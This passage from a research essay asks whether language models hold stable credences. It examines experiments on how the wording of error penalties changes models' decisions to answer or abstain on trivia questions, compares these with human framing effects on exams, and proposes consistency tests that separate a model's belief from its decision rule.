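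Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely a belief. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level, that confidence predicts abstention almost by definition, but it predicts correctness only as well as the model's knowledge allows. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence everything the token probabilities could predict and tested what remained. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (median 0.49). Kumaran interprets the remainder as readiness to commit to an answer.

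Suppose a new description of the penalty makes a model stricter about when to answer but leaves its belief that the answer is 1869 at 0.80. If the model's stated confidence partly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, it might now report 0.70, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the wording had changed the belief.

Kumaran's test shows that part of a model's stated confidence is unrelated to correctness, but not whether that part is belief. It could be mistaken belief, since a model that was unreasonably sure of some answers would report high confidence in them and commit to them without being right more often. For models that reason first, Kumaran treats token probabilities as only a partial measure, because a single answer token captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

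In Gemma 4 31B, activations recorded just after the answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.66 for correctness. This suggests that the order in which the model would give up its answers was largely settled before the prompt's wording could influence it. The cutoff still depended on the prompt, since the models abstained less overall when Kumaran used a neutral prompt without the standard one's warning to be cautious. Those two prompts aren't equivalent, because a warning is a reason to be stricter, but a change in wording could also move the cutoff while leaving the order mostly unchanged.

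### Training the rule

If wording mainly affects the rule, training a model to follow the rule might remove the effect. Moon tried this by fine-tuning the final OLMo 3 7B checkpoint on 2,276 trivia questions, using the *Nature* wording at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The examples trained the model to answer only when the untrained model's P(True), adjusted to match its accuracy, exceeded the threshold. These targets used beliefs fixed before training, so the model only had to learn the decision.

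The trained model didn't learn a general threshold rule. It answered 31% of test questions at the 50% threshold used in training, but only 17% at a 30% threshold not used in training, where it should have answered more. The table compares how the trained and untrained models responded to different wordings, with ranges covering three training runs.

| Prompt | Implied threshold | Answered, untrained | Answered, trained |
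|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 38% | 1% |
| Original plus brevity line | 0.75 | 97% | 93–94% |
| Wrong answers lose 1 point | 0.5 | 40% | 32–38% |
| Wrong answers lose 3 points | 0.75 | 42% | 32–39% |
| Wrong answers lose 4 points | 0.8 | 46% | 36–42% |
| Paraphrase A | 0.75 | 2% | 1–2% |
| Paraphrase B | 0.75 | 93% | 30–47% |

Training almost eliminated answers under the original wording and more than halved them under paraphrase B, which also states the 75% threshold. It had only a modest effect on the prompts that state penalties alone, and the trained model still answered slightly more often when the penalty for an error was 4 points than when it was 1. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question reversed nearly all of the training's effect.

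Moon suspected that two training thresholds were too few, especially since only 3% of the training questions called for an answer at 90%. A further run trained the model on thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. This model answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and its decisions reversed as the threshold rose on only 0.1% of questions, down from 14.6%. But with the brevity line it again answered 93%, so its decisions still depended on the wording around the threshold as well as the threshold itself.

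The model seems to have learned to abstain when it sees a familiar prompt, rather than to compare a credence with a threshold. The evidence comes from one training method on one small model, and the four-threshold version was a single run. A similar adapter for Qwen2.5 7B did better at the unseen 75% threshold, gaining 0.09 points per question over always abstaining, but the wording tests covered only OLMo 3.

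Moon also tried training the reported belief, by teaching OLMo 3 to state the adjusted P(True) as its confidence. In two of the three runs, the model reported 29% for almost every answer, so its confidence could not be used to decide which answers to withhold.

Applying the threshold outside the model, as Moon did with adjusted P(True), avoids the wording problem because the model never receives a description of the penalty. But the results depend on how well the evaluator has adjusted P(True). When Moon adjusted it on TriviaQA questions and applied it to PopQA at a 75% threshold, the policy scored worse than always abstaining.

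### The missing measurement

None of these experiments recorded a model's confidence in its own answer under each of two equivalent wordings. Moon collected P(True) and stated confidence without any penalty in the prompt. Wang and colleagues collected confidence with the penalty present, but they changed its size but not its description. Smolin and Wilder compared equivalent wordings, but their statistical model assumes that the language model's belief about each case is the same under every wording.

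The measurement is needed even for the largest wording effects. A change in belief could fully explain the gap between paraphrases A and B in the untrained OLMo 3 checkpoint only if rephrasing the instruction moved its credences across the 75% line on at least 90% of the questions. That is hard to believe, but existing measurements don't rule it out. When Moon mentioned no penalty, this checkpoint reported high confidence, which fits its decisions under paraphrase B and contradicts those under A. But no one has asked for its confidence with paraphrase A in the prompt.

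An experimenter could place each wording before a request to judge a fixed answer, such as 1869, and record in separate conversations whether the model answers or abstains. Fixing the answer ensures that a switch to a different answer isn't mistaken for a change in confidence. If the wording changes the model's belief, the probabilities should differ between the two prompts, but the same curve should relate probability to the rate of answering under both. If it changes the rule, the probabilities should match, but the probability at which the model answers half the time should differ. Using both P(True) and stated confidence would help show whether a shift reflects belief or readiness to commit. For open models this takes little compute, since reading P(True) for 500 questions under two wordings, with the options in both orders, requires 2,000 short prompts.

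## What a failure of invariance shows about credence

Rewording an error penalty without changing the stakes can reverse most of a small model's decisions. It is tempting to conclude that such a model has no credence in its answers, or none that affects what it does. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a model chooses by comparing one stable credence with the stated payoffs, it makes the same choice under equivalent wordings, apart from random variation.
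2. Some models make different choices under equivalent wordings, and random variation is too small to explain the differences.
3. Therefore, these models don't choose by comparing one stable credence with the stated payoffs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it applies to only some models. The final OLMo 3 checkpoint changed at least 90% of its decisions between two paraphrases of the same rule, whereas Smolin and Wilder found that wording had little effect on the strongest models they tested.

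A failure of invariance also doesn't show that these models have no credences. A model could have a stable credence of 0.8 that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 without that credence affecting whether it answers, much as a gambler can know the odds and still place a bad bet.

Premise 1 also needs three assumptions. The model must value outcomes according to the stated payoffs, it must recognize that the two wordings set the same threshold, and it must not treat the choice of wording as evidence about the question. If any of these is false, a model with a stable credence that guides its choices can still fail the test.

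### Taking the payoffs at face value

Giving extra weight to losses would explain why GPT-5 mini abstained more in I-CALM when the prompt included a penalty, but the size of the effect is a problem for this explanation.

One schedule gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.2 for abstaining. If the model multiplies losses by a weight w, its threshold is (w + 0.2)/(w + 1), which is 60% when w is 1. GPT-5 mini abstained on 31.2% of questions under this schedule. Without a penalty, it abstained on 26.3% even when the threshold was 80%. If the threshold alone determined how often it abstained, the penalty must have pushed its threshold above 80%, which requires w to exceed 3. For GPT-4o, the estimate of w from coin-toss gambles was 1.09.

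Loss weighting does not explain OLMo 3's results. It predicts more abstention when the penalty is described as a deduction, but OLMo 3 answered 42% of questions when errors lost 3 points and only 2% under the paraphrase that gave credit for abstaining.

Explaining a wording effect by some other value, such as a liking for answering whenever a prompt mentions deductions, is useful only if that value also predicts something else, such as a larger wording effect when the possible losses are larger. This is because any behavior fits some utility function if utility can depend on the wording. Yamin and colleagues make the same point in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* about a utility that can depend on the details of each case, as well as on the agent's action and the outcome.

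### Recognizing the same threshold

Someone with a credence of 0.6 who wants as many points as possible may not realize that a 3-point deduction calls for 75% confidence. If they guess that the threshold is about one half, they will answer under the deduction but abstain when told to answer only above 75%. They miscalculated the threshold, but their credence is the same in both cases.

Some models seem to make this mistake. OLMo 3 answered slightly more often as the deduction grew from 1 point to 4, which suggests that it wasn't calculating a threshold. Other small models contradicted their own probabilities much less often when the prompt told them to calculate expected values. They evidently had usable probabilities but failed to combine them with the payoffs without that instruction.

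But poor arithmetic can't account for the largest wording effect. The two paraphrases that reversed at least 90% of OLMo 3's decisions both state the 75% threshold, so the model had nothing to calculate.

### What a wording can reveal about the question

A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because the listener also learns which one the speaker chose. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions "information equivalent" if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's preference for one of them. They argue that treating logically equivalent descriptions differently is irrational only when they are also information equivalent.

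Their experiments show that speakers choose descriptions systematically. In one, which Sher and McKenzie recount in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the colors reversed. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five black sides. People tended to mention the color that had come up more than expected, so a listener who hears "black three out of six times" has some reason to think that black was the rarer color on the die.

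In another experiment, participants read about a research team and then described it to an imaginary supervisor. They were much more likely to mention the success rate of an impressive team than that of an incompetent one, although both had the same rate. A supervisor who rates a team more highly after hearing about its successes may therefore be making a sensible inference. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same kind of explanation for why people prefer beef labeled "75% lean" to beef labeled "25% fat".

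The underlying argument follows from Bayes' theorem. If speakers use wording A more often when some condition holds than when it doesn't, hearing A should make a listener more confident that the condition holds than hearing the alternative wording would.

For error penalties, the condition could be that the exam is hard. Suppose half of all exams are hard, and examiners use a deduction on 60% of hard exams and 30% of easy ones, and the equivalent abstention credit on the rest. An examinee who sees a deduction should put the probability that the exam is hard at 0.30/(0.30 + 0.15), or 67%. One who sees a credit should put it at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.35), or 36%.

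Suppose that 1869 seems like the obvious answer to the Suez question, but that hard exams contain more trick questions. The examinee's credence in 1869 would be 0.65 if the exam were certainly hard and 0.85 if it were certainly easy. The average of these, weighted by how likely the examinee thinks each possibility is, comes to 0.72 under the deduction and 0.78 under the credit. With a threshold of 0.75, the examinee should abstain under the deduction and answer under the credit, even though the payoffs are equivalent and credence guides both decisions.

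A language model could plausibly learn such an association from text. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams, which penalize errors, are notoriously competitive. But the evidence that people draw this kind of inference is weakest for choices between a certain result and a gamble, which is the kind of choice abstention involves. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe two disease programs, one that would save 200 of 600 people for certain and one that gave a one-third chance of saving everyone. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The description was therefore a clue to the speaker's preference, but Sher and McKenzie consider the evidence too sparse to say whether such clues matter much in risky choices.

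### Checking whether the wording was informative

If a model treats a deduction as a sign that the questions are hard, its confidence should fall along with its rate of answering. In the example above, the model's stated probability should then be 78% under the credit wording and 72% under the deduction wording.

The available evidence doesn't favor the idea that a deduction lowers a model's confidence by suggesting that the exam is hard. If it did, a heavier deduction should presumably lower confidence further, but in the RiskEval benchmark, stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for an error rose from 0.1 points to 100.

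In a related comparison, Yamin and colleagues gave models medical cases and asked for the probability of a disease, then asked again with a prompt that explained how the forecast would be scored. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the two probabilities differed about as much as repeated answers to the original prompt did. For Llama-4 Scout, they differed substantially more. The scoring rule in the prompt rewards honest forecasts and doesn't penalize a decision, so this is only indirect evidence about error penalties.

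A drop in confidence alone wouldn't show that the model had made a reasonable inference, because stated probabilities also change for no good reason. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probabilities that a stock's next return would fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, instead of their sum, 78.33%. A bettor could exploit this for a guaranteed profit, and Andrews and Sarkar measure inconsistency by the largest such profit. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase that profit tenfold.

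An experimenter could test whether the model infers difficulty from the wording of the scoring rule or just reacts to the wording itself by telling it, in both prompts, that a coin toss had determined the wording. The wording that mentions deductions would then be as likely on easy exams as on hard ones, so it would carry no information about the questions. If the model believed this and still abstained more under one wording, information about difficulty would not be the reason.

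The wording might also suggest a different role to the model. A points rule can make it respond as a student taking an exam, and a money rule as a gambler or financial adviser. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends giving a model one role for each set of questions and testing consistency within it, since it isn't clear that the model's probabilities should agree across roles. A fair test of invariance should therefore state the same role in both prompts. If the model still changed most of its decisions, one could say that each prompt created a new agent with its own credences, but those credences would be too short-lived to count as stable.

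### Human examinees under equivalent scoring rules

People also fail tests of invariance, and examiners gave them such tests long before language models existed. The standard correction for guessing subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer. NCME's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-choice Tests* (2025), a teaching module from the National Council on Measurement in Education, gives it as

score = R − W/(C − 1)

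where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options per question. An examinee who gets 25 right and 12 wrong on a test of 50 five-option questions, leaving 13 blank, scores 25 − 12/4 = 22.

An equivalent rule removes the deduction and awards 1/C of a point for each blank. The same examinee would then score 25 + 13/5 = 27.6. Multiplying this by C/(C − 1) and subtracting 50/(C − 1) gives 34.5 − 12.5 = 22, the original score. The conversion works for any set of answers to this test, so the two rules rank examinees in the same order. Both imply a threshold of 1/C, the chance of guessing correctly at random, which is 20% with five options.

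Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Flascher found that examinees don't always treat such rules alike. In *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* (2002), they gave participants imaginary tests and asked how certain they would need to be before answering. In three experiments, the last of which used a task more like a real test, participants guessed more when they expected a low grade or when the scoring rule emphasized losses. But the scoring rules were not exactly equivalent, so the emphasis on losses may not have been the only cause.

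*Decision making under internal uncertainty*, by Bereby-Meyer, Meyer and Budescu, offers a cleaner comparison. Participants took a general-knowledge test with 34 solvable questions and 6 unsolvable ones. One scoring rule used only gains and the other only losses. Answering every question was the best strategy under both, but participants answered more readily under the losses-only rule. Leaving a question blank was never better, whatever the participant's credence, so a difference in credence couldn't justify the difference in behavior.

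Attitudes to risk can also make examinees respond differently to penalties for errors and rewards for blanks. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules*, by Espinosa and Gardeazabal, proves that the two rules are equivalent only for risk-neutral examinees. The rules can be adjusted to be equivalent for risk-averse examinees too. In a field experiment with real exams, the differences between the rules matched the predictions for risk-averse examinees.

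Some wording effects remain when the final marks are identical. A field experiment at the University of the Balearic Islands in 2018–19 involved 537 students taking midterm exams that counted for 20% to 33% of their course grade. On one 20-question exam, half of the students read that a correct answer earned 5 points, a wrong one lost 1.25 and a blank earned nothing. The others read that they would start with 100 points and lose 6.25 for each wrong answer and 5 for each blank. A student with 16 right answers, 1 wrong and 3 blank would score 78.75 under either rule.

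Across all the exams, students who read the losses-only version left 18% fewer questions blank, a drop of about 2.5 percentage points, or half a question per student on a 20-question exam. Every set of answers earned the same mark under both versions, so a student who cared only about the final mark should have answered the same way in either case, however much they disliked risk. But other field experiments reworded deductions as gains and found no effect on blanks.

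### Whether these failures count against human credences

The usual explanation for the students' behavior is that their credences stay the same but they value the results differently. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, and they give losses more weight than gains. Suppose a student gives losses twice the weight. Under the usual rule, a wrong answer feels like losing 2.5 points against a possible gain of 5, so the student's threshold is 2.5/7.5, or 33%. Under the losses-only rule, a wrong answer and a blank are both losses, so doubling them leaves the threshold at 20%. A student with a credence of 0.25 would leave the question blank under the first rule and answer it under the second.

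On this account, the student has one credence and compares it with two thresholds. The failure shows only that the student doesn't maximize expected marks. Tversky and Kahneman viewed framing effects the same way, taking them as evidence against rational choice theory as a description of people, not as evidence that people have no beliefs.

However, this explanation doesn't cover everything the students did. Those who read the losses-only rule answered more questions but got no more of them right, and they seem to have done worse on questions that nearly everyone attempted. The wording may have distracted them or made them anxious, which would affect how well they thought about the questions as well as how willing they were to answer.

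If any failure of invariance ruled out credences, these students wouldn't have any. Few people would accept that conclusion, so defenders of model credences can reasonably say that the same standard should apply to models. But this argument only applies to models whose failures are similar in kind and size to the students'. The students' rate of blanks changed by a few percentage points, while OLMo 3 went from answering almost no questions to answering almost all of them. There is also much more independent evidence that people have beliefs. A student who believes that an exam is on Tuesday will tell friends so, study on Monday and turn up on the day, and that one belief explains all three actions.

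A sceptic could accept the comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. Perhaps people don't have precise credences either, and numbers such as 0.8 belong to an idealized theory that fits them only roughly. Human failures of invariance would then be evidence that people's beliefs don't come with exact numbers, but not that people lack ordinary beliefs. Model failures could be interpreted the same way, but we would first need reasons to think that the model has ordinary beliefs.

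### One belief with a different conversion for each wording

Interpretationism makes the question one of degree. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, under which the hypothesis that a system is rational and has certain beliefs and desires only has to predict its actions "sufficiently well". A few failures of invariance are compatible with this, but large and frequent failures are a problem for the hypothesis because they make its predictions worse.

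Smolin and Wilder think it is useful to describe even their weaker models as having degrees of belief. These models' decisions varied with the same hidden number under every wording, but with different cutoffs. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may not store its belief as a probability. It would then convert the belief into a decision separately for each prompt, and the conversions might not agree.

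The sceptic replies that a belief explains less if it needs a separate conversion for each wording. In Smolin and Wilder's analysis, each decision prompt has its own curve with two adjustable numbers. Twelve prompts describe the stakes, so their curves use 24 such numbers, whereas a single rule shared by all the wordings uses two. An observer using separate curves also has to see how the model behaves under a new wording before predicting its decisions there, while an observer using the shared rule can calculate the implied threshold and predict them immediately. For weaker models, the shared rule predicted much less accurately.

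Smolin and Wilder acknowledge the extreme version of this worry, that one hidden number can reproduce any behavior if the conversions are flexible enough. For example, 13 yes-or-no decisions could be stored as the first 13 binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. That number would encode the model's behavior without representing a degree of belief in anything. Smolin and Wilder therefore require every curve to rise with the hidden number.

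That requirement makes the idea of one belief with several conversions partly testable. Suppose that under the points wording, a model answers the Suez question but abstains on a question about when the Panama Canal opened, and that under the confidence wording it does the reverse. If this happens reliably over repeated runs, no choice of thresholds can explain it with one credence for each question. The decisions under the points wording require a higher credence in the Suez answer than in the Panama answer, and those under the confidence wording require the opposite.

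The original argument can be repaired by comparing which questions the model answers under each wording. If a model has one credence per question and each wording only sets a cutoff, the questions it answers under the stricter wording should be a subset of those it answers under the other, apart from random variation. This premise still assumes that changing the wording doesn't reorder the credences, but not that the model values points at face value or calculates the threshold correctly. A model that reliably broke this pattern would be much better evidence against a stable credence than one that only abstained more under one wording.

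Moon's published averages don't show which questions OLMo 3 responded to differently, so we can't tell from them whether it broke the pattern. The closest evidence suggests that the order in which Gemma 4 31B would give up answers was largely set before it received the abstention prompt, but nobody tested whether that order stays the same under equivalent descriptions of a penalty.

### A consistency test that assumes no utility function

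Yamin and colleagues developed another method that doesn't assume what a model values. They ask for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, then test whether any roughly rational agent that really held that probability could have made those decisions. The agent may have any utility function that depends only on its action and the outcome, and its choices may be partly random. The agent can also defer, which resembles abstaining and can have its own penalty.

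Such an agent has to meet two conditions. Its choices must shift toward suitable actions as its stated probability rises, as they did for most of the tested models. Its stated probability must also reflect everything it knows about the outcome that affects its decision. Suppose a model gives patients in two groups a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses the disease only in one group. If the disease turns out to be more common in that group, the model's decisions must draw on information that its 30% figure leaves out.

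All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the second condition. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted the patients' real conditions from those probabilities alone, then again with the model's decision added. Adding the decision reduced the average squared error by 15% for Llama-4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at two reasoning levels. For DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at the lower level, the margin of error included zero improvement. Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the failures.

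A failure here supports a clearer conclusion than a failure of invariance, because unusual values and mistaken thresholds can't explain it. It shows that no agent in this broad class would make these decisions if the stated probability were its actual credence. But a different credence, which the model didn't report, may still have guided the decisions. The strongest models' failures were small, which suggests that their reported probabilities were close to such a credence.

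The same test could apply to abstention. An experimenter would record a model's stated confidence in an answer, whether it gave or withheld the answer, and whether the answer was correct. If withheld answers were wrong more often than given ones at the same stated confidence, the decision would contain information that the stated confidence didn't. Running the test separately under each wording would show whether the model's decisions fit its stated confidence better under one wording than the other. A model could pass under both wordings and still not be invariant, because the test allows a different utility function for each wording.

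### Why invariance alone is weak evidence of credence

A model that always abstains passes every test of invariance. Its behavior is equally consistent with very low credences in all its answers and with accurate credences combined with an extreme dislike of errors. A program that prints "I don't know" without reading the question would also behave this way.

Other consistency tests have the same limitation. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent, since no combination of bets guarantees a profit against those forecasts. Andrews explains that the theorems behind such tests show that if choices satisfy certain conditions, some set of beliefs and values would produce them, but those beliefs and values could still be terrible. Yamin and colleagues likewise describe passing their test as closer to failing to disprove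 the reported belief than to proving that the model holds it.

Requiring the model to respond to the stakes rules out constant abstention, but it isn't enough. A model can learn from text that a deduction of B points implies a threshold of B/(1 + B), then compare that threshold with a crude sign of difficulty, such as how famous the subject of the question is. Suppose it gets 85% of questions about famous subjects right and 40% of those about obscure ones, and compares these figures with the threshold. At a threshold of 30% it answers everything, at 75% only questions about famous subjects, and at 90% nothing.

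This model is invariant, responsive and calibrated. On 100 questions split equally between the two groups, with a 3-point deduction for errors, it answers the 50 about famous subjects, for an expected score of 50 × (0.85 − 0.45) = 20. But it does this without assessing whether any particular answer is right.

The 85% is arguably a crude credence, like a reasonable forecast of rain based only on the season, but it stays the same whatever answer the model gives. An experimenter could test for this by supplying an answer and asking the model whether to submit it. If the proposed year is 1869 in one prompt and 1859 in another, a model that uses information about when the canal opened should be more likely to submit 1869, while a model that relies on the canal's fame would be equally likely to submit either.

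The table shows how five simple policies would do on these tests if the model knows the right year.

| Policy | Same decisions under equivalent wordings | Abstains more at higher thresholds | Prefers 1869 to 1859 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | yes | no | no |
| Abstain on obscure subjects at every threshold | yes | no | no |
| Compare the subject's fame with the implied threshold | yes | yes | no |
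| Compare a credence with the implied threshold | yes | yes | yes |
| Compare a credence with a different cutoff for each wording | no | yes | yes |

The first three policies pass the invariance test even though they have no credence in the proposed answer, and the last policy fails it even though it has one.

Logical relations between answers provide a further check. "The canal opened in the 1860s" must be at least as probable as "the canal opened in 1869", because the second statement implies the first. A model that relied only on the canal's fame would give both the same score, which is permissible, but giving the vaguer claim a lower score would be an error. Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. Interventions that improved calibration left such errors unchanged. A model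 could make the same errors under every wording of an error penalty, so a test of invariance wouldn't detect them.

The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment passed a test of invariance, and their decisions also changed with the stakes and with the probabilities they reported from case to case. A fixed habit of acting or declining could not produce that variation. An equally demanding experiment on quiz answers would vary the wording, the size of the penalty and the proposed answer together.
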